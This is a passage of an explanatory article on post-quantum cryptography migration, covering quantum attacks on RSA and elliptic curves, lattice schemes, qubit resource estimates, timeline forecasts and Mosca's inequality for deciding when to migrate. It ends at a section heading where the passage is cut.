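# Moving to Post-Quantum Cryptography Before Anyone Can Break the Old Kind: How the Decision Is Made and Judged

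## What is being replaced, and why no one can prove the replacement safe

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret over a line anyone can tap, and check each other's identity. Each party publishes one key and keeps a matching key secret. The internet has mostly used two kinds of system for this. RSA, which dates from 1977, depends on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography (ECC) depends on the difficulty of the discrete logarithm problem, which is to work out how many times someone applied a known operation to get from a known starting point to a known result. A large and reliable enough quantum computer would solve both problems quickly.

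Nobody has publicly built a quantum computer that can break RSA and ECC, but governments and companies are already replacing them with post-quantum cryptography. *Frequently Asked Questions about Post-Quantum Cryptography*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines this as methods that run on ordinary chips and aim to resist attack by both ordinary and quantum computers. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that by October 2025, more than half of the human traffic reaching the company, which sits between many websites and their visitors, used post-quantum encryption.

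### Secrecy and identity in a web connection

When a browser opens a bank's website, the pages are encrypted with a symmetric cipher such as AES, which requires both ends to have the same key. The browser can't just send the key, because an eavesdropper would get it too, so the two ends run a key exchange. In X25519, the elliptic-curve method that protected almost all web traffic in 2024, each side picks a secret number, computes a public value from it and sends that value to the other. Each side then combines its own secret with the other's public value to get the same key. An eavesdropper sees only the two public values and would have to solve a discrete logarithm to find the key.

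Key exchange alone doesn't let either side verify whom it has agreed a key with. An attacker in the middle could agree on one key with the browser and another with the bank, then read the messages while passing them along. Signatures prevent this attack. A certification authority signs a certificate that ties a public key to the bank's web address, and the bank signs the key exchange with the matching private key. The browser checks both signatures.

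A future quantum computer threatens these two jobs on different schedules. Anyone can record encrypted traffic now and read it once the machine exists ("harvest now, decrypt later"), so a conversation held today under X25519 is already at risk. But a machine that first runs in 2040 can't be used to impersonate a bank to a browser in 2026, so websites only have to change their signatures before the machine arrives. Even so, Cloudflare expects signatures to be the harder and slower half of the migration, partly because the new ones are large enough to slow down some short-lived connections.

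### What Shor's algorithm breaks, and why AES mostly escapes

The threat to RSA and ECC goes back to 1994, when Peter Shor of AT&T found a fast way to factor numbers and compute discrete logarithms on a quantum computer. His method turns factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. Take the number 15 and look at the powers of 7, keeping only the remainder after division by 15. They run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then start again, so the pattern has length four. Half of four is two, 7 squared leaves the remainder 4, and the numbers on either side of 4 are 3 and 5, the factors of 15. (For larger numbers one takes a greatest common divisor at the end, and sometimes has to start over with a different base.)

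For a 600-digit number, about the size RSA commonly uses, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find by checking one position at a time. A quantum computer can work on a superposition of all the positions at once, and the quantum Fourier transform then makes the wrong pattern lengths cancel out. In *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, Shor proved that the number of steps grows only as a polynomial in the number of digits, but he conceded that nobody knew how to build the machine. *Open questions*, MIT lecture notes by Corrigan-Gibbs and Kalai (2024), puts the best ordinary method for an n-bit number at roughly 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps, which grows faster than any polynomial.

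One algorithm can break so many systems because factoring and the discrete logarithms in common use are special cases of the hidden subgroup problem. Trail of Bits' *Quantum is unimportant to post-quantum* makes this its main criticism of the old systems, because an efficient solution to that problem on any kind of computer would break nearly all of them.

AES has no such pattern to find. The best known quantum attack on it is Grover's algorithm, a generic search that finds the right key among N candidates in about √N steps (Sarah D., 2024, *On the Practical cost of Grover for AES Key Recovery*). For a 128-bit key, that is about 2^64 steps, which sounds feasible and has persuaded many people that AES keys must double in length.

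Valsorda's calculations in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys* undermine this conclusion. Grover's steps have to run one after another, so splitting the search across 65,536 machines cuts each machine's work by a factor of only 256, compared with 65,536 for an ordinary search. If quantum computers performed one operation every microsecond and ran for ten years without a fault, breaking a single AES-128 key would take about 140 trillion quantum circuits of 724 error-corrected qubits each, all working at once. Valsorda puts the total work at about 2^104.5, against about 2^26 operations for a 256-bit elliptic-curve key. The first figure also multiplies in the number of qubits, but the gap is so wide that this hardly affects the comparison. NIST also still accepts AES-128, so the migration can leave the symmetric cipher alone.

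### Five families of replacements

Cryptographers have looked for public-key systems without the weakness Shor found, and the candidates fall into five main families. Lattice schemes, first proposed in 1996, hide a secret as a point or a short step in a regular grid with hundreds of dimensions. They are reasonably compact, and NIST chose them through a public competition for both of the main US standards of 2024, ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures. Code-based schemes began with Robert McEliece's 1978 system. The sender deliberately adds errors to a message, and only the holder of the private key knows how to correct them. The encrypted messages are small, but a public key can take up hundreds of kilobytes.

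Hash-based schemes provide only signatures. They need only a hash function, a scrambling function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, but their signatures can be as large as 50 kilobytes. Multivariate schemes rely on the difficulty of solving many quadratic equations in many unknowns. Isogeny schemes hide a route from one elliptic curve to another, and they are the only family that began as a response to quantum computers. Well into the competition, researchers broke a leading multivariate candidate, Rainbow, and a leading isogeny candidate, SIKE.

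### Learning with errors in small numbers

ML-KEM rests on a variant of a problem called learning with errors, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. Regev, in *The Learning with Errors Problem*, illustrates it with four unknown whole numbers. All the arithmetic runs modulo 17, as on a clock with 17 hours: only the remainder after division by 17 counts. The attacker sees a list of equations, two of which are

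14s₁ + 15s₂ + 5s₃ + 2s₄ ≈ 8

6s₁ + 10s₂ + 13s₃ + 1s₄ ≈ 3

and knows that each right-hand side may be off by one in either direction. The secret is (0, 13, 9, 11). Putting it into the first equation gives 195 + 45 + 22 = 262, which leaves 7, so the published 8 is one too high. The second is exact.

Without the errors, school algebra would solve these equations by multiplying and adding them to eliminate the unknowns one at a time. But multiplying an equation by 5 turns an error of 1 into an error of 5, and adding two equations adds their errors. On a 17-hour clock, an uncertainty of 8 in each direction covers every hour, so the equation carries no information. With hundreds of unknowns, this happens long before the method finds any of them.

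The same list of equations can serve as a public key. To send one bit, the sender adds up a few equations picked at random. The two above sum to 3s₁ + 8s₂ + 1s₃ + 3s₄ ≈ 11. For a 0 the sender transmits this as it stands; for a 1 the sender first moves the right-hand side about halfway round the clock, by 8, which makes it 2. The receiver, who knows the secret, works out that the left-hand side is really 10. An 11 is close to that, so the bit is 0, and a 2 is nowhere near, so the bit is 1. An eavesdropper who doesn't know the secret can't tell a nearly true equation from a false one. (A real scheme has far more equations, so that nobody can simply try all the possible sums.)

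Such a scheme needs large keys, because with n unknowns it has to publish on the order of n² coefficients. Designers save space by building the equations in blocks. They choose one row of coefficients at random and get the others by shifting it along, changing the sign of each number that wraps around, so a block takes only n numbers to write down. Lattices with this symmetry are called structured, and those without it are called unstructured. ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices. Around 2010 Regev wrote that nobody knew how to exploit the symmetry, though he said a way might exist. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic presented a quantum algorithm that, at least in theory, does exploit it. *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), accepts that the speed-up comes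 from this kind of structure.

### Why security is an assumption

Nobody has proved that learning with errors is hard, or that factoring is. Cryptographers call such an unproved belief a hardness assumption. Problems whose answers a computer can check quickly make up the class NP, and those it can also solve quickly make up P. Finding a private key is a problem of the first kind, because anyone who guesses the key can quickly check it against the public key. If P equalled NP, a computer could also find the key quickly, and no public-key system would be secure. A proof that one of these systems is secure would therefore prove that P differs from NP, which is the best-known open problem in computer science. Goldreich's *On the Use of Complexity in Cryptography* makes the same point about one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Much of modern cryptography depends on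 these functions, and they can exist only if P differs from NP.

Even a proof that P differs from NP would not prove the replacement secure. As Corrigan-Gibbs and Kalai explain, it would show only that certain problems have some hard instances. A cryptosystem draws its keys at random, so it needs a problem that is hard on most instances. It also needs a way to generate a hard instance together with its solution. Hard instances may exist even if nobody can generate them this way.

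Key exchange also has a weaker theoretical foundation than signatures, because cryptographers can build signatures from any one-way function but don't know how to build a secure key exchange from an arbitrary one. The closest attempt, by Ralph Merkle, takes the honest parties n steps and an attacker about n². If the honest parties do a million steps, an attacker needs only about a trillion, which is far too few for security. Because signatures need only a one-way function, *The Complexity of Public-Key Cryptography* (Barak, 2017) classifies them as private-key cryptography, even though they use public keys. The signatures that authenticate a web connection can therefore fall back on a weaker assumption than the key exchange that keeps it secret.

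Learning with errors has an advantage here. Regev showed that a method for solving random instances could be used, with the help of a quantum computer, to solve the hardest instances of certain standard lattice problems. Random instances are therefore hard if those lattice problems are hard for quantum computers in the worst case, which is again an assumption.

The evidence for all these assumptions is that people have tried to break them and failed. Barak suspects that if a mathematician had found a fast factoring algorithm in December 1977, months after RSA became public, scientists would have concluded that public-key cryptography was inherently impossible, although the mathematical facts about every other scheme would have been the same.

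In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm, with a computer-checked proof, that refuted a well-regarded assumption called the exponential time hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi put forward in 1999, held that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables, takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Many other hardness results relied on it. Those results have lost that support but are not thereby false, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow stressed in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The algorithm does not improve on known methods for some other famous hard problems, such as the travelling salesman. But CIRG mentions new classical attacks (ones that need no quantum computer) on structured lattices, which use the algorithm and run slightly faster than exponential time.

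### Bits of security, and attacks on paper

To compare schemes, cryptographers estimate the cost of the best attack they know and quote it in bits. A security level of 128 bits means about 2^128 operations, and each extra bit doubles the work. For a sense of scale, Valsorda considers a 64-bit key and a processor that tests one candidate every five nanoseconds. It would need nearly 3,000 years alone, but 65,536 such processors would finish in 16 days. NIST sidesteps some of the guesswork by defining five levels through comparison with symmetric ciphers and hash functions. Cloudflare lists these examples, in which SLH-DSA is the hash-based signature standard and a "collision" is a pair of inputs with the same hash:

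| Level | At least as hard as | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | finding an AES-128 key | ML-KEM-512, SLH-DSA-128s |
| 2 | finding a collision in SHA-256 | ML-DSA-44 |
| 3 | finding an AES-192 key | ML-KEM-768, ML-DSA-65 |
| 4 | finding a collision in SHA-384 | – |
| 5 | finding an AES-256 key | ML-KEM-1024, ML-DSA-87, SLH-DSA-256s |

Breaking Level 1 security is already far out of reach. *Update on category 1 security*, a post on NIST's public forum, cites an estimate that finding an AES-128 key takes 2^143 elementary logic operations. It estimates that an ordinary attack at that level would need 6 to 10 orders of magnitude more resources than a nation state might have.

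A security level is based on the attacks known at the time. In 1987 a speaker could claim that the most powerful supercomputers would not factor a 664-bit RSA number in a hundred years. NIST's formulas now give such a key about 65 bits of security, and Trail of Bits considers breaking it well within reach of academic researchers. Designers allow for attacks to improve. Valsorda says the usual choice is ML-KEM-768, at level 3, because progress against lattices might reduce it to level 1, which would still be enough.

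Theoretical results are often asymptotic. They describe how the work an attack requires grows as the keys grow without limit, and they leave out constant factors, which may be enormous. For example, the refutation of the exponential time hypothesis has a running time whose exponent is proportional to n·log log n/√(log n). With logarithms to base 2 and the unknown constant generously set to one, the exponent for 1,024 variables is about 1,076, which is worse than trying all 2^1,024 combinations. Under these assumptions, the method is consistently faster than brute force only beyond 65,536 variables.

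By contrast, the formula for Anthropic's lattice attack makes it look more dangerous than it is. For a fixed number of blocks, the running time is n^O(log n), where n is the size of one block, and n is 256 in both ML-KEM and ML-DSA. With every hidden constant set to one, that comes to 256^8, or 2^64, which would be alarming. But CIRG estimated that the attack would need far more than 2^1,000 quantum operations against even the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still infeasible. The standards also gain strength by adding blocks while n stays at 256, so the formula doesn't show how the running time grows when users pick a larger key. The attack is a real discovery about structured lattices, but it is nowhere near a practical break, meaning an attack that someone could carry out at the key sizes in use.

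### When the old schemes fall, and whether the new ones hold

No one knows when RSA and ECC will fail. NIST reports that some people expect a code-breaking quantum computer by 2030, many think 15 to 20 years is more likely, and others say 30 or more. A mathematical advance might also break them without a quantum computer, since nobody has strong evidence that factoring is hard even for classical computers. On December 2, 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use, though with no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency did not specify which systems were affected (Paoletto, 2026, *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). Experts who spoke to Geller saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026,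 *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*).

How long the replacements will stay secure is just as uncertain. Barak observed in 2017 that without factoring and discrete logarithms, public-key encryption rests on a single well-studied foundation, the related problems of lattices and error-correcting codes. Corrigan-Gibbs and Kalai suspected in 2024 that very few people outside the intelligence agencies study how well those lattice problems resist quantum computers, and they thought a fast quantum algorithm was a real possibility. Anthropic's 2026 results include new theoretical support for unstructured lattices, which CIRG counts as meaningful evidence that the mainstream unstructured schemes are secure. But the panel also thinks it reasonable to expect improvements in the near future to the attack on structured lattices, the kind used in the standards,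 and it does not know whether they will make the keys that people actually use easier to break.

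## Estimating when a quantum computer could break current encryption

Forecasting when a quantum computer could break RSA and ECC requires estimating how large a machine the attack needs and then guessing when someone will build it. Since 2019, researchers have sharply reduced the estimated size, and some of that reduction doesn't assume better hardware. Guesses about the date still range from 2029 to never.

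### Physical and logical qubits

The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, in *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs* (2026), divides a quantum attack into three layers. The top layer is the algorithm, Shor's method and its later refinements, which needs almost perfect qubits (the quantum counterparts of bits). The middle layer is error correction, which makes such qubits out of unreliable ones. The bottom layer is the hardware. Researchers are improving all three at once.

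The unreliable qubits, called physical qubits, are devices such as a tiny superconducting circuit or a single atom held by a laser. Most estimates assume about one operation in a thousand goes wrong. An attack on RSA-2048, the common version with a 2,048-bit number, takes billions of operations, so without error correction it would fail almost immediately. A logical qubit spreads the information of one qubit over many physical ones so the machine can find and repair errors as they occur.

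The usual way to build a logical qubit from physical ones is the surface code, which arranges the physical qubits in a flat grid and repeatedly compares neighbouring ones. The comparisons show where an error has probably occurred without reading the stored information, which would destroy it. If physical operations succeed more than about 99% of the time, a larger grid makes the logical qubit more reliable. Below that threshold, the checks add more errors than they remove.

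To estimate the resources an attack would need, researchers count the logical qubits and operations in the algorithm, choose an error-correcting code strong enough to protect the computation until it finishes, and work out how many physical qubits that takes. They mostly count Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit if two others are both 1, because quantum arithmetic depends on these gates and running them with error correction takes many physical qubits and a lot of time.

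### RSA-2048: from 20 million qubits to under a million

*How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimated that the task would require 20 million physical qubits. Earlier comparable estimates were in the hundreds of millions. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) lowered the estimate to under one million, with a running time of less than a week. It kept the 2019 assumptions: a square grid in which each qubit connects only to its neighbours, an error rate of 0.1%, a round of error checks every microsecond, and control electronics that react within ten microseconds.

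Part of the reduction came from arithmetic. The 2019 method held several numbers of about 2,048 bits in quantum memory and needed roughly 6,200 logical qubits. In 2024 Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher found a way to do the calculation approximately and in pieces, using remainders after division by small primes to keep the intermediate values small. Their method used far fewer qubits but about 2 trillion Toffoli gates, compared with 3 billion in 2019. Gidney then cut the number of gates to 6.5 billion, with about 1,400 logical qubits. The rest of the reduction came from error correction, through denser storage for idle qubits and a more efficient way to prepare the special quantum states that Toffoli gates consume.

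His total shows how such an estimate works. The attack takes about nine runs of twelve hours each. During a run, about 1,600 logical qubits must each survive 43 billion rounds of error checks. If each fails once in 10^15 rounds, a run has a 93% chance of finishing without an error. A logical qubit that reliable needs 1,352 physical qubits in active use, or 430 in dense storage. At peak, the machine needs about 550,000 physical qubits for 1,280 stored logical qubits, 177,000 for another 131 in active use, and 170,000 for the area that performs the gates. The sum is just under 900,000, which he rounds up to a million to leave some slack.

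These figures are rough estimates. Gidney and Ekerå asked readers to treat theirs that way, because doubling the error rate alone would add more than 10% to the number of qubits. The 2025 estimate also assumes a grid with no defective qubits, as Ivezic (2026) points out in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates*. Real chips have some, and working around them adds overhead.

### Elliptic curves need a smaller machine

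A 256-bit elliptic-curve key is harder for an ordinary computer to break than a 2,048-bit RSA key, but easier for a quantum computer, as Andersen and Greplova (2026) explain in *Expert commentary: what do new quantum resource estimates mean for encryption*. Elliptic-curve keys can be short because the mathematical problem protecting them is harder for ordinary computers. That extra difficulty doesn't hinder Shor's algorithm, and shorter keys mean it has smaller numbers to compute with.

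In March 2026 a team led by Google published a new estimate for 256-bit curves. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, give two versions of the attack, one with 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates and the other with 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million gates. Either version needs at least 70 times fewer gates than Gidney's attack on RSA. On a superconducting machine with the same error rate and flat grid as his, they estimate that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits would be enough, almost 20 times fewer than in the best earlier estimate. (Google withheld the circuits and published a cryptographic proof that it had them.)

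The running time depends on the speed of the control electronics. If each Toffoli gate takes 15 microseconds, 70 million of them take about 18 minutes and 90 million about 23. Half the work doesn't require the victim's key, so an attacker could do it in advance and then break a newly revealed key in about nine minutes. By October 2026, *Sub-900-Qubit secp256k1 Circuit Within Google's Bound* (Ivezic, 2026) had reported a circuit for the central step, adding two points on the curve, that used only 893 qubits and stayed within Google's limit on gates.

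### Fewer qubits, harder wiring

The surface code is wasteful because it protects each logical qubit separately and uses only connections between neighbours. Quantum LDPC codes link distant qubits and protect many logical qubits in one block. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) used them to lower the estimate for breaking RSA-2048 to under 100,000 physical qubits, assuming the same error rate and timings as Gidney. Iceberg Quantum, the Sydney company where they work, revised the design in October 2026. Its new estimates for breaking RSA-2048 were 3.7 days on average with 72,000 qubits, and 5 days with 99,000 qubits on superconducting chips.

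Nobody has yet shown that a superconducting chip can have the wiring that the February design requires. Babbush and colleagues note that the design connects each qubit to ten others, including distant ones, and that its codes lacked thorough simulations and fast methods for locating errors. They think a design with half a million qubits on a simple grid is better understood and probably easier to build.

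Using atoms as qubits avoids the wiring, because lasers can move any two atoms next to each other. Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed such a machine for the company Oratomic in *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*. One of their codes encodes 1,224 logical qubits in 4,350 physical ones. Adding qubits for computing and for preparing special states brings their smallest design to 9,739, which the title rounds to 10,000.

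Using fewer qubits makes the attack slower. The estimates assume that a round of error checks takes a millisecond, a thousand times longer than on superconducting chips, though recent experiments needed several milliseconds. With 11,961 qubits, breaking one 256-bit elliptic-curve key would take about 264 days. By the paper's formula, the smallest design would need about two and a half years. With 26,000 qubits, the time could fall to 10 days, but only if the machine can perform many gates in parallel using a method that researchers have tested only in small simulations.

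| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware assumed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gidney and Ekerå | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | superconducting, flat grid |
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week | superconducting, flat grid |
| Iceberg, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 99,000 | 5 days | superconducting, long-range links |
| Cain and colleagues | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days | movable atoms |
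| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit ECC | under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes | superconducting, flat grid |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit ECC | 11,961 | 264 days | movable atoms |
| Cain and colleagues | 256-bit ECC | 26,000 | 10 days | movable atoms |

The table helps interpret summaries such as Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, which describes a fall in the number of qubits needed from tens of millions to a million, then 100,000, then 10,000. Each figure is accurate, but the assumed hardware changes twice, and the last step also switches from RSA to elliptic curves. Under comparable assumptions, the estimate for RSA-2048 fell about twentyfold between 2019 and 2025. The later drops depend on machines with abilities that engineers have only partly demonstrated.

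Companies that build quantum computers have also made estimates for their own designs. IonQ, which uses charged atoms as qubits, estimates that breaking 256-bit elliptic curves would take 20,000 qubits and under 26 days. The French company Alice & Bob estimates that breaking RSA-2048 would take 22,593 qubits and three days (Ivezic, 2026, *Alice & Bob*). The company's "cat qubits" are designed to suppress one of the two basic kinds of error before any correction starts. These firms have a commercial interest, but others have also found that tens of thousands of good, well-connected qubits might be enough.

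### What the machines can do so far

In his spring 2026 slides, *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the cryptographer JP Aumasson described the quantum computers of the day as research prototypes with about 100 qubits and no practical interest. The most advanced atomic machines had gone somewhat further. Cain and colleagues cite an experiment that performed error-corrected operations on up to 500 atoms, with error rates about half the error-correction threshold. Another experiment trapped 6,100 atoms at once. Aumasson objects that it was not a quantum computer, because it involved no error correction and no entanglement (the linking of qubits that quantum computing depends on). Cain and colleagues also say that it did no computing. They believe the separate achievements can be combined in one machine, but nobody has done it.

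In July, IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago announced a computation on logical circuits that was beyond the leading classical simulation methods, and gave grounds for trusting the answer. In December, *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* (Rojas, 2026) described a calculation on 70 logical qubits, about a seventeenth of the 1,200 needed for Google's smaller attack. The attack also requires the qubits to remain intact through tens of millions of Toffoli gates.

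How far away a code-breaking machine looks therefore depends on the type of hardware. Oratomic's design needs 11,961 atoms, 24 times the 500 now working, while Google's needs half a million superconducting qubits, thousands of times the hundred or so that exist. *Quantum computing and blockchains*, from the investment firm a16z crypto, maintains that no platform comes close to the hundreds of thousands or millions of qubits the attack needs. The 2026 designs lower that requirement, but every existing machine still falls well short.

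One also cannot estimate the date simply by extending a graph of qubit numbers. Babbush and colleagues compare quantum computing to the early car industry, when steam, electric and petrol vehicles competed and no single measure captured progress. They expect progress to jump when engineers overcome a particular obstacle, such as getting errors below the threshold or linking separate modules. A platform could stall at one of these obstacles for years, or get past several in quick succession.

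### The argument over factoring records

Sceptics prefer to judge the field by the numbers it has factored. More than thirty years after Shor discovered his algorithm, the standard demonstrations of it still factor numbers such as 15 and 21. Claims to have factored larger numbers have often relied on tricks, such as choosing two prime factors so close together that an ordinary computer finds them immediately, or using the known answer to simplify the circuit. In 2025 Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus mocked these records by reproducing them with an 8-bit home computer, an abacus and a dog, whose three barks gave a factor of both 15 and 21.

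Records for elliptic curves are also tiny. Project Eleven, a company that works on protecting cryptocurrencies from quantum attack, has publicised a demonstration on a 15-bit key, which has at most 32,768 possible values. A laptop can try them all in a moment. Ordinary computers keep setting factoring records. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher used the AI model Claude and idle graphics chips to factor the 270-digit number RSA-896, as Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. RSA-2048, which has 617 digits, remains out of reach for that approach. A sceptic can fairly ask why anyone should expect quantum computers to go from factoring two-digit numbers to factoring RSA-2048 within a few years.

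A quantum computer that makes one error in a thousand operations can run only very short computations, so without error correction it can factor only very small numbers, however many qubits it has. Its builders may spend years getting errors under control without factoring anything larger. Once they have reliable logical qubits, they mostly need more of them to go from breaking small keys to breaking real ones. By the Google team's formula, breaking an n-bit elliptic-curve key takes roughly 4.5n logical qubits. That is 144 for a 32-bit key, which anyone can break on an ordinary computer, and about 1,150 for the 256-bit keys in use. *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines* (Valsorda, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who compares the demand to factor 35 first with asking the Manhattan Project in 1943 for a small nuclear explosion.

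A number's size is a poor measure of how hard it is to factor with Shor's algorithm. For example, 21 is only slightly larger than 15 but much harder to factor. The algorithm squares a base over and over, and each new square normally requires another multiplication. Modulo 15, repeatedly squaring 7 gives 7, 4, 1 and then stays at 1, so only two multiplications have any effect. No usable base needs more than two. Modulo 21, repeatedly squaring 2 gives 2, 4, 16, 4, 16 and never reaches 1, so every multiplication is needed. A few bases are as easy for 21 as for 15, but choosing one deliberately amounts to using the factors the algorithm is meant to find.

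Babbush and colleagues warn that small demonstrations may give no useful warning of a larger attack. If the leading machine overcomes its main obstacles before anyone uses it to break a 32-bit key, it may break a 256-bit key soon afterward. They also doubt that whoever is ahead would publish the 32-bit result. In their view, a public break of a 32-bit key might mean that the migration had already failed.

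The factoring record is therefore not a useful measure of progress. That doesn't show that a code-breaking machine is close, and it leaves outsiders with less to check. Better public measures are how many logical qubits a machine runs together, how rarely they fail, and how many Toffoli gates the machine completes before a logical qubit fails. If those figures stopped improving for several years, sceptics would have a much stronger case than the factoring record gives them.

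### Surveys and forecasts

The best-known attempt to put a date on the threat is a survey by the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research body. The institute asks experts to choose from broad bands of probability for a quantum computer breaking RSA-2048 within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years. It publishes the experts' names but by default doesn't link them to their answers. Bernstein reports that in the 2022 edition, the median expert put the risk at 50% by 2037. At the extremes, one expert gave 50% by 2027 and another gave less than 30% by 2052.

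These dates are 15, 5 and 30 years after the survey because those were the periods on the form. The median expert's estimate might have reached 50% for a date a year or two before 2037, but the survey couldn't show that. The answers also aren't independent, since the experts read the same papers and follow the same company plans. Surveys also become outdated quickly, and these experts answered in 2022, before Gidney's twentyfold reduction and the Google and Oratomic papers.

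Bernstein thinks forecasters commonly make two mistakes. One is to track the number and quality of qubits while treating the algorithms as fixed. His example is a series of yearly charts by the researcher Samuel Jaques, which plot the latest hardware against the requirements of an attack. In January 2023 Bernstein objected that the requirements were changing too, and Jaques replied that he didn't expect them to change much. They have since changed so much that Jaques issued a correction.

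Estimates should also allow for the possibility that attackers may be further ahead than the public. In 2023 Bernstein gave a median of 2029 for the first secret attack on RSA-2048 and 2032 for the first public demonstration, and in June 2026 he stood by both dates. He based the three-year gap on his models of what attackers invest, but says it could as easily be one year or five. Nobody outside a secret programme can check it. He assumes that the first machine costs about $1 billion and breaks about 33,000 elliptic-curve keys in a year, so not all encryption would fail in 2029.

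At the other end, Aumasson expects no such machine before 2040, though he prefaces this with "Nobody knows" and a list of possible dates that runs from 2030 to 2300 and "never". This contradicts Bernstein directly, since both have seen the same estimates. They differ over how fast engineers can turn hundreds of qubits into tens or hundreds of thousands, and no published result settles that. Aaronson wrote in April 2026 that hardware and error-correction specialists he trusts now consider a code-breaking machine possible by around 2029. (Google has also chosen 2029 as its target for finishing the migration, but a deadline is not a forecast.)

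In *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026), Gidney, who has done as much as anyone to lower the estimates, puts the chance of a code-breaking machine "within years" above 10% but not above 50%. He considers that high enough for people who work in security to act on. Valsorda, who says he is not a physicist, reached the same conclusion that spring and gave up his earlier view that there was still time to redesign systems around the larger new signatures. He argues that anyone responsible for other people's data must ask whether they can be sure no such machine will exist in 2030. With credible experts warning that one might, he doesn't see how a non-expert could put the chance below 1%.

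## Deciding when to start

An organisation needs more than a forecast to decide when to begin. A hospital and an online shop can agree on the odds of a code-breaking quantum computer and still have good reasons to move years apart. The usual argument for moving early can be applied in steps. For each kind of data, a planner adds the time it must stay secret to the time needed to change the systems protecting it, then compares the total with the time left before such a computer arrives. If the total is longer, the planner weighs the cost of moving against the likely loss. Finally, the planner asks whether the benefits of waiting another year would justify the added exposure.

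### Harvest now, decrypt later

An attacker can copy encrypted traffic as it crosses the network, along with the public values from the key exchange, and work out the key once a code-breaking machine exists. *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) points out that copying requires only access to the traffic and room to store it, not code-breaking skill. According to Blanco-Romero and colleagues, cited in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration* (Shaw, 2026), storage is cheap, so the limit is access to the traffic.

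Switching to post-quantum encryption doesn't protect data that attackers have already copied. Each item therefore has its own deadline, which *A Global Readiness and Sovereignty Capability Model for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* (2026) defines as the date a quantum computer can break current encryption minus the time the item must stay confidential. For the data that must stay secret longest, that deadline may already have passed.

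Outsiders can't measure how much encrypted traffic is being recorded for later decryption, because victims have no way to notice a passive tap. Three US agencies had earlier warned that adversaries might be doing this. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that in December 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA) said they already were. That gives a foreign ministry good reason to worry, but a furniture shop has much less reason, since perhaps nobody has kept its traffic.

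Collecting encrypted data now to decrypt with a future quantum computer works only if the data is secret. Bitcoin's transactions are already public, so they are not exposed to this attack. Justin Thaler, a Georgetown University computer scientist who wrote the a16z crypto article on blockchains, complains that even the US Federal Reserve has described Bitcoin as vulnerable to it. An attacker could use a quantum computer to forge the signatures that authorise Bitcoin payments, but only after a capable machine exists.

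### Mosca's inequality

The usual rule of thumb for when to start comes from Michele Mosca, a co-founder of the Institute for Quantum Computing in Canada, who presented it at a workshop in 2013. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the years the migration takes, and z the years until a code-breaking machine exists. If x + y is greater than z, some data will become readable while it still needs protection. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in the Quantum World*, gives the example of data that must stay secret for 5 years when the machine is 15 years away, which leaves just under 10 years for the migration.

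Suppose, for illustration, that a hospital's records must stay secret for 20 years, its migration takes 5 years, and a quantum computer that can break its current encryption arrives in 15. The secrecy period and the migration add up to 25 years, so the hospital should have started ten years ago. If it starts today, a record sent this afternoon will be readable for the last 5 years of its secrecy period, and one sent just before the migration finishes will be readable for the last 10. Records sent in the past five years will also be exposed, whatever the hospital does now. Migrating is still worthwhile, because each further year of delay exposes another year's records.

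For a web login, x is close to zero, because the browser checks the bank's signature in a fraction of a second and never uses it again. With y at 5 and z at 15, the bank has ten years to spare, but only for the proof of identity. A password that the customer types into the same page and keeps for years has a long x, and Valsorda thinks it is very hard to ensure that everything sent over a connection will be worthless within three years.

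Planners can do little about x or z, so they would like to shorten y. Loebenberger, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *On the Formalization of Cryptographic Migration*, explain why that is difficult. They draw a migration as a network of components, with an arrow from each component to whatever has to change before it or along with it. An application can't switch until its cryptographic library has. Two programs that talk to each other must switch together, unless someone builds a way for old and new to coexist. Components that depend on each other in a loop form a cluster, which has to move in one step. The paper proves that reasonably large projects can be expected to have tangled dependencies of this kind, which prevent teams from working in parallel, so extra staff help less than a manager might hope. An automated inventory of even a small installation can list tens of thousands of components.

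### A range of dates instead of one

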